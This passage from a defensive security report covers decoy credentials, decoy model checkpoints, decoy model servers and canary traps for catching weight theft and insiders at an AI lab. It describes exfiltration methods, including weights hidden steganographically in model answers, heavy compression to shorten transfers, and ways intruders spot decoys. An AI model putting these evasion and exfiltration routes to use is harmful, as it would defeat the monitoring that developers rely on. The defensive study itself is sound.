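Every decoy needs an entry in a register. Bourke and Grzelak's system stores the location of each key and the person responsible for it. The lab should also record which real credentials an intruder could reach along with each decoy, because anyone who took the decoy has probably taken those as well. After an alert, the responder can cancel them from a prepared list, with less risk of missing one, which is what happened to Grafana Labs in 2026.

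Most staff should not see this register. Grafana Labs recommends announcing decoys and posting common names and locations on an internal wiki, because a few of its employees had set some off while exploring. This reduces false alarms, but the example lab's intruder can read any wiki page that the researcher can. The lab could instead tell everyone that decoys exist and ask them not to try credentials they don't recognise. A few security staff would keep the register on a system that researchers' accounts cannot access.

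How often a decoy needs replacing depends on its type. According to Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials*, temporary AWS credentials last up to 36 hours, so a script would have to renew the lab's decoy session token daily. Long-lived keys need less work, but they should not be much older than the real keys around them. If the lab replaces its real keys every three months, a two-year-old key looks neglected or even suspicious. After a decoy raises a real alert, Grafana Labs keeps it for the investigation and plants a new one, ideally under a different name.

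Each alert also needs a named responder and a deputy. Grafana Labs sends its alerts to a chat channel and the on-call engineer, then to security managers.

### When honeytokens fail

An intruder may never come across a decoy. The tester who plays the intruder can search for the decoys with the usual tools, and the lab can then move any the tester misses.

Backup software reads every file, so a decoy file that raises an alert on any read will raise a false one every night. A canary key inside the same file doesn't, because copying a key does not use it. Programs that test the keys they find are harder to deal with, because testing a key does use it. After the 2025 break-in, Grafana Labs searched its own repositories with TruffleHog, the same program the attacker had used. A lab that ignored all alerts from TruffleHog would have missed the attack. It should ignore only those that come from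 its own scanner's address during a scheduled search.

Security products can set off beacons too. Thinkst's *Why am I seeing this note?* explains that one such product opens suspicious PDFs in an isolated environment to see what they do. Thinkst labels the resulting alerts but tells customers not to ignore them.

A decoy can trigger an alert that nobody reads. Palo Alto Networks gives its decoy-account alert a severity of "Low", so a team that looks only at serious alerts would miss it unless someone changed the setting. Microsoft (2024) retired one type of honeytoken alert on 30 June 2024 and told customers to write their own query instead. Anyone who overlooked the notice would have been left with a decoy that no longer triggered that alert. The lab should therefore use each kind of decoy on purpose, perhaps once a month, and check that the alert reaches the phone of the person on call.

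Finally, an intruder may recognise a decoy. Zeltser notes that researchers have catalogued features of the decoys that Thinkst hosts, and suggests that organisations with more to lose should host their own. Using several kinds of decoy also helps, since an intruder who spots one may still trigger another. Recognition might even help. Bourke and Grzelak say that intruders who learn of decoys get nervous and may leave real credentials alone, but they give no figures for how often this happens.

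## Building decoy checkpoints and decoy model servers

A decoy checkpoint has to look like a terabyte of trained weights, whereas a honeytoken can be one line in a settings file. The example lab has planned the manifest, the alert and the story that a contractor left the folder behind, but it still has to decide what else to put in the folder.

### Passing a first look

An intruder who lists a store's contents sees file names, sizes, dates and folders before opening anything, and can check whether they are consistent. A large checkpoint normally has its weights split into numbered parts of a few gigabytes each. It also includes the manifest, a configuration file that describes the model's architecture, and tokenizer files, which convert text into the numbers that the model processes. If the lab's real checkpoints have 200 parts of 5 GB, the decoy should too.

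The configuration also has to match the size of the folder. At 2 bytes per weight, 1 TB holds 500 billion weights. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, has roughly 12 × L × d² weights in its layers, where L is the number of layers and d is their width. A configuration with 100 layers and a width of 20,480 therefore implies about 503 billion weights, or about 1 TB. With 60 layers, it implies only about 600 GB, and an intruder could spot the mismatch without reading the weights. The lab should not copy these settings from its real model, because a thief needs the architecture to run stolen weights.

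The folder's name should follow the evaluation team's habits, including any untidy ones. A training run normally leaves a series of checkpoints, logs and an entry in the experiment tracker. The contractor's story explains why this store holds only one copy, but the tracker should still contain a run with matching dates. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of honeypots and language models, reports that a lack of such signs of use often gives decoys away. Default settings can also expose them. The review cites a project that used just 20 signatures of default responses to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet.

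### What to put in the files

| Contents | Cost | Credibility | Harm if stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Little computing, plus storage | Good until someone analyses or runs them | None |
| An old or weak model of the lab's own | Storage only | Best, because it is real | A working model and clues to the lab's methods |
| An openly available model, altered | A download and some engineering | Works when run, but an expert may recognise it | Almost none |

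Random weights are of little use to a thief, even one who tries to repair them by retraining. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) heavily compressed two small models and retrained them, and for comparison retrained random weights the same way. The retrained random weights scored 25.6% and 27.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. The original models scored 56.5% and 70.5%.

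The lab can give the weights in each decoy layer the same average and spread as those in a real one. But trained weights also contain correlations that help them compress, so an intruder who compresses part of the decoy may notice that it shrinks too little. Running the model would show whether the weights are real, but a researcher's workstation can't run a model with a terabyte of weights.

An open model used as a decoy would run normally if tested, but the intruder might compare its weights with those of known models. The lab could disguise the weights with a method that Brown and colleagues studied as a way to protect real ones. In a basic attention layer, two matrices, W_Q and W_K, affect the model's output only through the product W_QᵀW_K. For any invertible matrix O, the lab can replace W_K with O W_K and W_Q with (O⁻¹)ᵀW_Q. This changes the individual weights but not the product,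 so the model behaves the same. The lab would need to disguise the other layers in a similar way. The disguise would defeat only a quick check, because a careful intruder could compare the products instead.

Random weights are enough for the contractor's folder, because the lab wants its alert when someone opens the manifest, well before anyone could test the weights. On the training cluster, where an intruder might have the processors to run a model, an altered open model would be worth the extra work. The cluster's file system may also allow a sparse file, which is listed as 1 TB but takes up almost no disk space. The file reads as all zeros, so it fools only someone who lists the folder without opening the file.

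### Where the alert comes from

The storage service's record of a read is the earliest useful signal. On Amazon's cloud, the ordinary log files usually take a few minutes to arrive, so the lab would need the events forwarded directly to meet its one-minute target.

The lab can get a second signal by encrypting the decoy with a separate key in the cloud provider's key service. The storage service then has to request that key when someone reads the files, and any use of the key is suspicious because it decrypts nothing else. The lab still has a record of the request if an intruder turns off read logging for the store. Some providers reuse keys for a while to reduce the number of requests, so the lab should disable that feature for the decoy.

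The last signal is an unusually large transfer, which can reveal theft of the real checkpoint as well as the decoy. Anthropic introduced a related defence in 2025, limits on outgoing traffic meant to stop anyone from taking a full set of weights, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). But a thief can make the transfer smaller. An alarm set at 100 GB would catch a full copy of the lab's 1 TB checkpoint but miss a copy compressed to a sixteenth of its size.

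### How much time a decoy buys

The table gives the time needed to send the example checkpoint over three lines, at full size and after compression.

| Line speed | 1 TB (full size) | 250 GB (4 bits per weight) | 62.5 GB (16 times smaller) | 10 GB (100 times smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 h 13 min | 5 h 33 min | 1 h 23 min | 13 min |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2 h 13 min | 33 min | 8 min | 80 s |
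| 10 Gbit/s | 13 min | 3 min 20 s | 50 s | 8 s |

Suppose the intruder downloads the whole decoy at full size before he turns to the real checkpoint, and the engineer on call cuts the connection 45 minutes after the first read. At 100 Mbit/s, the intruder has about 3% of the decoy by then. At 1 Gbit/s, he has a third of it and none of the real weights. At 10 Gbit/s, he finishes both downloads in under 27 minutes. The decoy delays him by 13 minutes at that speed, which is ample time for an automatic response but too little for the engineer.

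The order of the downloads matters as much as their speed. An intruder who downloads the decoy and the real checkpoint at once over the 1 Gbit/s line has about 17% of the real checkpoint when the engineer acts. If he opens only the decoy's manifest, the decoy triggers an alert but hardly delays him. If he takes the real checkpoint first, the decoy neither alerts the lab nor delays him.

Brown and colleagues claim that thieves could compress weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss. Their method replaces groups of weights with entries from a small table of typical values, then repeats the process on the remaining errors. After the theft, the thief retrains the model to repair the damage. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of its original size, and it lost 1.6 points on MMLU. At 1.5 bits per weight, a model with 7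 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though it also had much less retraining. They tested the most extreme compression on a 70-billion-weight model, but measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not run full evaluations. A lab should therefore base its plans on the 16-fold column, with the 100-fold column as a warning.

Compression shortens only the transfer. The intruder must still read the full terabyte inside the lab, which takes 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, and then compress it, so an alert on the read comes well before an alert on the transfer. Brown and colleagues don't say how long the compression takes. An intruder who downloads directly from the store to an outside computer has to transfer the files at full size.

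### Canaries inside model files

Defenders can also put a beacon in the model file itself. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* shows how to do this with pickle, a Python format that many older model files use. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when someone loads it. This is normally a security hole, since a malicious file can take over the computer that opens it, but NVIDIA uses it for defence:

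1. The defender gets a unique internet name from Thinkst.
2. A script adds code to the model file that looks up this name on loading. The model otherwise works as before.
3. The script places the file in an object store, where authorised users are unlikely to touch it.
4. A thief downloads the file and loads it. His computer looks up the name, and Thinkst alerts the defender.

Copying the file doesn't trigger this alert, so it comes only after the theft. Like other beacons, it fails if the thief stays offline. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, also block code of this kind by default.

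NVIDIA itself prefers safetensors, a safer format that rules this method out. A safetensors file holds only the weights and a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers. Loading the file runs no code from it, so a beacon planted there would not run. A lab that has moved to safetensors could still plant one pickle file, but it would stand out, and staff who loaded it would be running code from a model file, which the move was supposed to prevent.

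### Marks that identify a stolen model

A watermark in the weights can help a lab prove that a stolen model is its own. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer by making tiny changes to randomly chosen weights. The message can record when and where the lab made that copy, so different copies can carry different marks, as in a canary trap. Adding the message took a tenth of a second on one processor. The researchers could still read all of it after further training on 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

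They did not test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. Heavy compression also alters nearly every weight, so a lab should check that its watermark survives that too. The lab also needs the suspect weights to read the mark, and it may never get them if the thief keeps the model private.

Other marks target thieves who copy a model by querying it and training an imitation on its answers. According to *Let Them Steal* (2026), earlier defences plant patterns or hidden behaviours that show up in the imitation, so they detect or attribute the copying only after it has succeeded. The paper proposes misdirecting the thief's queries during the copying.

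### Decoy model servers

The lab can also build decoys of the servers that run its models. The best measurements of such decoys come from the public internet. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) imitated Ollama, a popular program for running open models that requires no login by default. Their decoy, Ollure, runs no model. It delays its replies by amounts they measured on a real installation, such as 2.1 to 2.9 seconds for processing a prompt and about 53 seconds for switching to another model. Ollure has a simple version that gives fixed answers and a fuller one that remembers each visitor for 30 minutes, shows visitors any changes they have made to the list of models, and answers basic arithmetic questions.

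They ran two copies of each version for 84 days, from June to September 2026, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the interactions were requests for information about the models or the service. The simple version attracted 1,799 addresses and the fuller one 1,859, so the extra realism made little difference to the number of visitors. Some visitors tried to read cloud credentials and password files or to install cryptocurrency-mining software.

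Very little of this activity resembled weight theft. Visitors sent Ollama's "pull" command, which downloads a model to the server, 3,832 times from 45 addresses. They sent the "push" command, which uploads a model from the server to somewhere else, only 24 times, and none of those requests named an actual model. This is unsurprising, because anyone can download the models that Ollama usually runs.

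In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) imitated 14 AI services, also without running a model, and recorded 24,192 requests in eight weeks. Nobody used their canary credentials. They attribute this to not having put any where thieves would find them. They also captured 601 requests that carried a program for stealing credentials. The program searched about 80 named settings where model servers commonly keep keys and returned what it found in the server's ordinary reply, so a defender watching only for new outgoing connections would miss the theft. The example lab could put canary credentials under some of those names on its real model servers.

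Neither study covers an intruder already inside a company's network, where the lab would place its decoy. A false server in the serving cluster could advertise the contractor's unreleased model. It has no legitimate users, so any connection should trigger an alert unless it comes from the lab's own security scanner. Hammouchi and Lenzini's containment method would suit this server well. They run all the false services under one user account and have the operating system block every new outgoing connection from that account. The block works even if the decoy software has a flaw.

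### Honeypots run by language models

A decoy with prepared answers fails as soon as an intruder asks something its designers did not expect. A language model can invent a reply to almost anything, without a real system behind it for the intruder to damage. Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honeyval* by having AI hacking agents attack imitations of 16 web applications. The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to honeypots run by language models and 30.7 to simpler ones with fixed rules. They recognised most of the rule-based honeypots but usually fewer than 40% of those run by language models. One agent did better, but it also mistook many real applications for honeypots.

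The honeypot replied slowly, with a median time of 3.3 to 13.7 seconds depending on the model, and agents repeatedly cited the delays as evidence of a decoy. Delays should matter less for a decoy model server, because people expect a language model to take a few seconds. Instructing the honeypot to persuade attackers that the application was secure lengthened the average attack to 101.9 requests but raised the detection rate from 24% to 45%.

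Hammouchi and Lenzini argue against putting a model behind a decoy model server, because a model costs more to run than static answers, its answers vary, and the intruder could misuse it. Static answers also suit the example lab, since its alert depends only on the first connection. A honeypot that gives many replies would not delay the attacker much either. At 3.3 seconds each, 78 replies take just over four minutes, although the attacker's own pauses would add to that.

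There is little evidence from real intrusions. Bridges and colleagues found that most studies had recorded unsophisticated automated attacks or tested a few human volunteers. They think honeypots run by language models are best suited to AI attackers, because simpler decoys work on simple scripts and skilled people will recognise the honeypots as fake.

### Thefts that never touch a decoy

An intruder who already controls a server that runs the real model has no need to search for a checkpoint. He can hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers, for example by choosing between equally natural words according to a code, and collect them through customer accounts he has set up. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days this takes as

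T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. For a model of 1.8 trillion weights, they assume compression to 1/32 of the original size, up to 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of up to 10%. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the theft takes about 188 days at those upper limits. Without compression it would take 6,000 days. One image per account per day cuts the compressed theft to less than four days.

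They also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which gives the thief a success rate of (1 − 0.001)ᵀ. For the text-only theft, that is 83% with compression and about 0.25% without it. The daily chance of detection is a guess, and they call it highly situational, but adding decoy checkpoints would not raise it in this case.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe a check that can slow the theft of weights hidden in a model's answers, in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The method records the random seed behind each answer, and a separate, trusted server checks whether the real model would have chosen those words. Hiding data in an answer forces some unlikely word choices, so the check can reveal it. On a 30-billion-weight model, this cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model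 through about 1 TB of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

Decoy checkpoints also fail to detect a thief who already knows where the real checkpoint is, who copies the weights from a server's memory, or who trains an imitation on the model's answers. They don't protect research ideas, which RAND notes are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

### What developers say

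No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it uses decoy weights. Anthropic has come closest. It said in an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, that it expected to lay traps for attackers as part of its AI Safety Level 3 security standard. Anthropic designed that standard to withstand sophisticated attackers other than states, and applied it when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The traps could include decoy weights, but they could equally be canary credentials or false servers. A developer that uses decoy weights would have good reason not to describe them, so the lack of public statements is weak evidence that they are rare.

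## Using decoys to detect insiders in a research organisation

If an evaluation researcher wanted to steal the model herself, the contractor's folder would be much less likely to catch her than to catch an outsider using her token. She can already read the real checkpoint in her team's store, so she doesn't need to try stray keys or open abandoned folders. A thief on the security staff would be even harder to catch, because he may have planted the decoys.

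Innocent researchers can look like spies. AI developers want their staff to read other teams' results, reuse old checkpoints and find out why experiments failed, so someone who opens an unfamiliar folder may just be doing her job well. Even so, the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human spying are primary risks to a developer's research ideas.

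### The Columbia experiments

The best-known experiments on decoys and insiders come from Columbia University and mostly concern people using somebody else's account. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues (2009), in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, call such a person a masquerader and someone who misuses his own access a traitor. The lab's token thief is a masquerader, and so are some employees. Ben Salem (2012), in *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, cites a 2010 survey in which 39% of insiders who committed electronic crimes had compromised an account, and 35% had used their own.

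Bowen and colleagues had no insiders to study, so they lured outsiders onto honeypots by posting working usernames and passwords in web forums and chat channels. The machines held real personal files with the names changed, along with decoys with names like "stolen passwords" and "credit card". Twenty people logged in during the first week, and five of them set off an alarm by using false email or university credentials from the decoys. Some of the others were probably just curious and would never have tried a stolen password. Nearly all the visitors opened decoys among the first few files they looked at, so an alarm triggered by opening a decoy would have caught far more people, including the curious ones. The researchers said they did not yet have a good way to test the system on traitors.

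Ben Salem ran larger studies, which first appeared in *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011). To measure false alarms, 52 computer science students, in groups of 13, planted decoys on their own computers and used them normally for about a week. To measure detection, 40 participants played thieves and searched a lab computer with more than 100,000 files for information they could turn into money. Software raised an alert whenever anyone read, copied or compressed a decoy.

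| Decoys on the computer | Innocent touches by 13 owners in about a week | Touches by 10 simulated thieves | Thieves' average time to first touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 56 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 71 | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 90 | 1.6 minutes |
| 40 | 24 | 96 | 1.3 minutes |

All 40 thieves touched at least one decoy within ten minutes, and 17 did so in the first minute. If the chance of catching such a thief were 90%, the chance of catching all 40 would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so the true chance for people like these is probably higher than 90%. The two slowest had looked in unusual places. One wanted online banking details and went to the web browser, while the other guessed that anything valuable would be in the administrator's files.

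To test the effect of intent, Ben Salem also gave each of three ten-person groups a different story about why they were using a computer with 30 decoys. Those given a malicious story touched nine decoys on average, and the others touched almost none. This suggests that repeated touches are much better evidence of bad intent than a single touch.

These results are more encouraging for catching someone with a stolen token than for catching a dishonest researcher. The thieves did not know the computer or suspect that it held decoys, and Ben Salem explicitly leaves out attackers who know about them. The owners had chosen the decoys' names and locations themselves. One called a file "TaxReturnSylvia.pdf" because he knew nobody called Sylvia. A lab can't mark decoys this way in a store that a whole team shares, because a dishonest researcher would recognise any sign that honest colleagues could.

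Opening a decoy is also weaker evidence against someone who has permission to open it. Ben Salem argues that access alone is evidence against a masquerader, who should not be on the machine at all, but that the evidence against an insider comes when he takes the information out or uses it. The decoy's contents therefore have to be believable, because an insider who realises a document is fake will not take it.

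### How often an alarm is true

Even a decoy that people rarely touch by accident will produce mostly false alarms if thieves are rare enough. Suppose each of the example lab's 600 research staff has a 0.5% chance per year of touching a decoy innocently. That gives 600 × 0.005 = 3 false alarms a year. Suppose also that the lab has one thief a decade, who has a 50% chance of touching the decoy. That gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 true alarms a year. The share of alarms that are true is

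0.05 / (0.05 + 3) ≈ 1.6%

For every thief the decoy exposes, about 60 innocent people will set it off, so a manager who treats each alarm as proof of theft will almost always accuse the wrong person. The decoy may still be worth having, because three alarms a year are easy enough to investigate.

The lab can improve these odds by moving the decoy away from ordinary work, or by looking for a second signal, such as a search through stores the person has never used, an unusually large transfer, or a touch on another decoy. The table assumes that better placement removes 90% of innocent touches without making a thief less likely to touch the decoy, and that the second signal accompanies 80% of thieves' touches but only 2% of innocent ones.

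| Arrangement | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decoy | 3 | 0.05 | 1.6% |
| Better placement | 0.3 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Second signal required | 0.06 | 0.04 | 40% |
| Both | 0.006 | 0.04 | 87% |

Requiring the second signal reduces the chance of catching the thief from 50% to 40%. The lab can avoid this loss by discreetly checking every decoy touch and using the second signal only to decide whether to open a formal investigation. The 2% figure may also be optimistic, because a new employee who explores everything is likely both to touch a decoy and to search unfamiliar stores.

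These figures are illustrative, and the Columbia students set off decoys much more often. Thirteen students with ten decoys each produced two innocent touches in about a week, or roughly eight per person per year. At that rate, 600 staff would produce about 4,800 false alarms a year. This estimate is pessimistic, because the students had decoys scattered through their own folders, and some touches probably came from media players scanning for music. But it shows how few innocent touches a decoy must get for the 0.5% assumption to be reasonable.

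Combining decoys with a profile of each person's behaviour can reduce false alarms but may not eliminate them. Ben Salem's software learned how each user normally searched for files, then checked whether they had touched a decoy when their searching looked unusual. This cut the false alarm rate from 1.12% to 0.77%. That rate applies to each short period of activity, so with one check every two minutes, it still means nearly two false alarms per person in an eight-hour day.

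In *Active Authentication*, Stolfo, Voris and Ben Salem (2014) reported testing a similar combination with 160 ordinary users and 22 simulated masqueraders. It detected 73% of the masquerade activity at a 2% false alarm rate. They calculated that a stricter setting would have a 95% chance of catching a masquerader within 15 minutes, with one false alarm per user in a 40-hour week, or 600 a week for the example lab. The calculation assumes that the three-minute checks are independent, but an intruder who escapes one may well escape the next for the same reason. The figures come from slides by Allure Security Technology, which held the exclusive licence to the patents.

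It is still worth combining signals, because attackers can often identify and avoid a detector that works alone, as Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues report from their own experience in *Designing Host and Network Sensors to Mitigate the Insider Threat*. A researcher who knows about the decoy checkpoint can avoid it, but she still has to move the real one to steal it, and another sensor may detect that.

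### Canary traps and marked copies

In a canary trap, the defender gives each person or group a slightly different version of a document and waits to see which version turns up outside. This can catch an insider who touches nothing unusual. In their benchmark for the fourth security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest altering training recipes, parameter settings or internal documents in this way. They also recommend marking copies of critical data with a unique identifier for each user or team.

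A few small differences are enough to tell many people apart. Suppose a training recipe has ten places where either of two wordings would do. That allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, enough to give each of 600 staff a different one. If a leaked extract contains only six of those places, it narrows the list to about nine people. The lab would then need other evidence, such as records of who opened the recipe in the month of the leak.

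An insider who compares two copies can see where they differ and mix the versions. He can also summarise the training recipe in his own words, which removes variations in wording but may preserve a false number. This is presumably why RAND's examples include parameter settings. But a false number can also mislead the lab's own researchers and might spoil an expensive training run. It would be safer to vary a detail that nobody uses in later work, such as an extra decimal place in an old result.

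Canary traps work slowly, if at all, because the lab learns nothing until a marked copy surfaces, as with watermarked weights. A match then shows only whose copy leaked. If the token thief had taken the document from the researcher's workstation, the match would still point to her.

### Hidden identifiers in uploaded documents

Staff may also disclose documents by pasting them into an AI service. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Samsung employees who pasted semiconductor source code into ChatGPT in 2023. It also cites a security company's data in which 34.8% of what employees submitted to AI tools was sensitive.

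They propose hiding an identifier in the text of a document and having the AI service look for it before the model reads anything. If the service finds one, it blocks or flags the upload. A beacon has to contact the defender from the reader's computer, but this identifier only has to survive until the text reaches the service. There are two ways to hide it:

- In an existing document, software replaces ordinary spaces with similar-looking ones, inserts characters of zero width, or swaps letters for near-identical ones from other alphabets. The visible text stays the same.
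- In an invented document, a small language model writes the text. At each step the model has several plausible next words, and the hidden identifier determines which one it uses. Anyone with the same model and the right settings can read the identifier back from the choices.

With either method, the service recovered every identifier after ordinary handling and routine text cleaning. When someone deliberately tried to remove the marks, a combination of invented text and special characters still worked 97% of the time. A poor combination of the methods reduced that figure to zero, because one layer of marks interfered with another. In a test against imitation ransomware that used a language model to choose its targets, the filter blocked the marked files before the program encrypted anything.

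Raz and colleagues report no false positives, meaning that the filter never mistook an unmarked document for a marked one. But the filter can't distinguish a thief from an employee who wanted a summary. If 50 researchers a year paste a marked document into an AI service for convenience, the lab will have 50 correct detections and possibly no thefts. For this lab, the identifiers may be more useful for preventing careless disclosure than for detecting theft, by warning employees as they upload a marked document.

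The method also works only if the AI service checks for the identifiers. An AI developer can easily add the filter to its own internal assistant, but an insider who wants to avoid detection can use a service without the filter or run an open model on a home computer.

### Rippling v. Deel

A lawsuit between two payroll software companies gives an unusually clear example of a decoy exposing an alleged insider. Rippling sued Deel in a federal court in California in March 2025, alleging that a manager in Rippling's Dublin office had spent months searching its internal Slack messages on Deel's behalf. He could do this with his ordinary Slack access.

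According to the complaint, Rippling already suspected the manager and set a trap to test whether Deel was directing him. Rippling's lawyer sent a letter to a few senior people on Deel's side, mentioning a Slack channel called "d-defectors" that supposedly contained embarrassing information about Deel. Rippling had only just created the channel, and its employees did not use it. Within hours, the complaint alleged, the manager searched for the channel and opened it. He later said in an affidavit for the Irish High Court that Deel had paid him to spy. Deel denied wrongdoing and brought its own claims.

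The trap avoided the base-rate problem in two ways. Employees had almost no innocent reason to search for the channel, because Rippling had given the name only to people outside the company. Rippling also had a suspect. If it put the chance that he was the spy at 50%, and expected a spy to search for the channel half the time and an innocent employee to do so one time in a thousand, then a search would raise the probability of his guilt to about 99.8%. The same search by a randomly chosen employee would imply a much lower probability of guilt.

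The decoy channel also served as a canary trap, since a search for its name linked the manager to the people who had received the letter. The example lab could try the same trap if it suspected a particular rival, but it probably has no way to pass a false name to a foreign intelligence service. Like Stoll's memos, the decoy helped people who already knew they had a problem find out who was behind it, but it did not uncover the alleged spying.

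### The theft from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took confidential files about the chips and software in its AI data centres. According to the indictment, he uploaded them over about a year, starting in May 2022. He copied material from the files into the Notes program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF and uploaded them to a personal account. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

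Decoys could have raised an alarm at several points, but the chance was not very good at any of them. Ding had a legitimate reason to read much of this material, so accessing one false chip document would have looked like ordinary work. Repeated access to decoys on subjects outside his job would have been more suspicious. He probably would not have used a canary credential, since he did not need anyone else's access.

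Copying the text into Notes would have removed any beacon or identifier stored in the original file's format. Marks in the text itself, such as unusual spaces or a distinctive false number, might have survived. He uploaded the PDFs from Google's own network, so a filter there could have looked for those marks if it could read the traffic. A decoy would probably have worked best at that point. A canary trap might have identified his copies later, but only if Google had obtained a document from the companies in China he was involved with.

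Google had a warning in December 2023 when, according to the indictment, it detected further uploads and questioned Ding. He said he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI company, searched its network records and found the earlier uploads. Ding's explanation was believable partly because such explanations are usually true. The example lab could reduce the risk of accepting a false explanation by searching the past year's records after any unexplained upload or access to a decoy, whatever the employee says.

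### Trust, research and whistleblowers

Decoys are less intrusive than some of the alternatives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe an insider-risk programme that combines building-entry records, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the contents of messages. A decoy records only the people who touch it. Staff may still resent their employer setting traps for them, particularly if they learn about the traps through an accusation. When the lab tells staff about the decoys, it can also explain what happens after an alert and promise not to discipline anyone for a single touch.

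Investigators should first consider innocent explanations. They can check whether a backup program or search tool opened the file, then ask the employee a neutral question. If they suspect theft, they may need to investigate before speaking to her, subject to employment and privacy law. In either case, a second person outside her team should review the evidence before anyone tells her manager.

False documents can also damage research. A colleague may cite an invented result, or the lab's internal AI assistant may find it and present it as fact. The Columbia researchers wanted decoys to be non-interfering, meaning that people could still find and use the real documents. The lab could keep decoys out of its search index and training data, give each one an expiry date, and name someone who can confirm privately whether a document is genuine. Hidden marks are safer than false content in documents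 that people need for their work.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed most about measures that slow down research or harm an organisation's culture. They generally agreed that strong security was needed and that it had serious drawbacks, but differed over whether the protection was worth those drawbacks for a particular organisation.

Whistleblowers face a more serious risk. An employee who gives a regulator a document about a dangerous model may look exactly like a thief, and a canary trap could identify her even if the regulator keeps her name secret. Bait such as a fake folder about a concealed safety problem would appeal to a conscientious researcher at least as much as to a spy. The lab should therefore choose bait that is useful mainly to a thief, such as fake weights or keys.

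Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection in their benchmark from the second security level onwards. Such a policy would offer little protection if managers could use hidden marks to find out who had complained. The lab could leave its reporting channels unmarked and have someone outside the management line hold the list that links marks to people. That person would release a name only for a suspected theft, and only after a lawyer had checked that the disclosure was not a protected report.

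## Choosing how many decoys to plant and where

The example lab has six real checkpoints and plans to add one decoy. More decoys would catch more thieves, but each needs an owner, a plausible story and a working alert, and each adds a folder that the 600 researchers might open by mistake. Simple counting gives a first estimate of how many to plant. Deciding where to put them takes some game theory, because an intruder who suspects decoys will choose targets differently.

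### Counting

Suppose the lab adds three decoys to its six real checkpoints. An intruder can read all nine but cannot tell them apart, so he opens four at random. There are 126 ways to pick four checkpoints from nine, and 15 of them include only real ones, so the chance that he opens no decoy is 15/126, or about 12%.

With R real checkpoints, d decoys and k folders opened, the chance of missing every decoy is C(R, k) / C(R + d, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

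| Decoys beside 6 real checkpoints | Intruder opens 1 | Opens 2 | Opens 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 71% | 43% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% | 12% |
| 6 | 50% | 23% | 3% |
| 12 | 33% | 10% | 0.5% |

The first decoy helps most, cutting the four-folder intruder's chance of escape from 100% to 43%. Going from six decoys to twelve lowers it by only another 2.5 percentage points.

The 12% figure is too optimistic for this lab because a thief needs only one real checkpoint. If he reads four manifests before copying anything, an alert on any of them comes in time. But if he copies each checkpoint as he finds it, only his first choice matters, and with three decoys that choice is a real checkpoint two times in three.

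The chance of an early alert also depends on which stores the intruder can access. The stolen token can read only one of the six stores, each of which holds one real checkpoint. Assume it is equally likely to be any of the six. If the lab puts one decoy in each of three stores, there is a 50% chance that the intruder's store has a decoy and, if it does, a 50% chance that he opens it before the real checkpoint, so the lab gets an early alert 25% of the time. Putting one decoy in every store raises that to 50%.

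### An intruder who can walk away

Counting assumes that the intruder opens folders whatever the risk, whereas game theory models his choice of whether to open them. A game consists of players, the moves open to each, what each player knows when he moves, and a payoff for every outcome.

In a very simple game, the lab plants d decoys beside its six real checkpoints. The intruder knows how many decoys there are but not which they are, and he either attacks one target at random or leaves. A real checkpoint gains him 10, a decoy costs him 15, and leaving is worth nothing. His average payoff from attacking is

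(6 × 10 − 15 × d) / (6 + d)

With three decoys this is about +1.7, so he attacks. With four it is exactly zero, and with five it is about −1.4, so he expects to lose by attacking when there are more than four decoys. If he gains g from a real target and loses c on a decoy, the threshold is R × g/c decoys, where R is the number of real targets. As a share of all targets, including decoys, the threshold is g/(g + c), which here is 40%.

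The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio of gain to loss matters. The attacker might lose access that took months to obtain, or expose tools he wanted to use elsewhere. If the weights were worth 100 to him and falling for a decoy still meant a loss of 15, the lab would need more than 40 decoys to deter him.

### Decoys that an intruder can partly recognise

Both calculations assume perfect decoys. Now suppose the intruder tests each target and attacks only those that look real. If his test wrongly rejects a share f of real checkpoints and correctly rejects a share q of decoys, the threshold of four becomes

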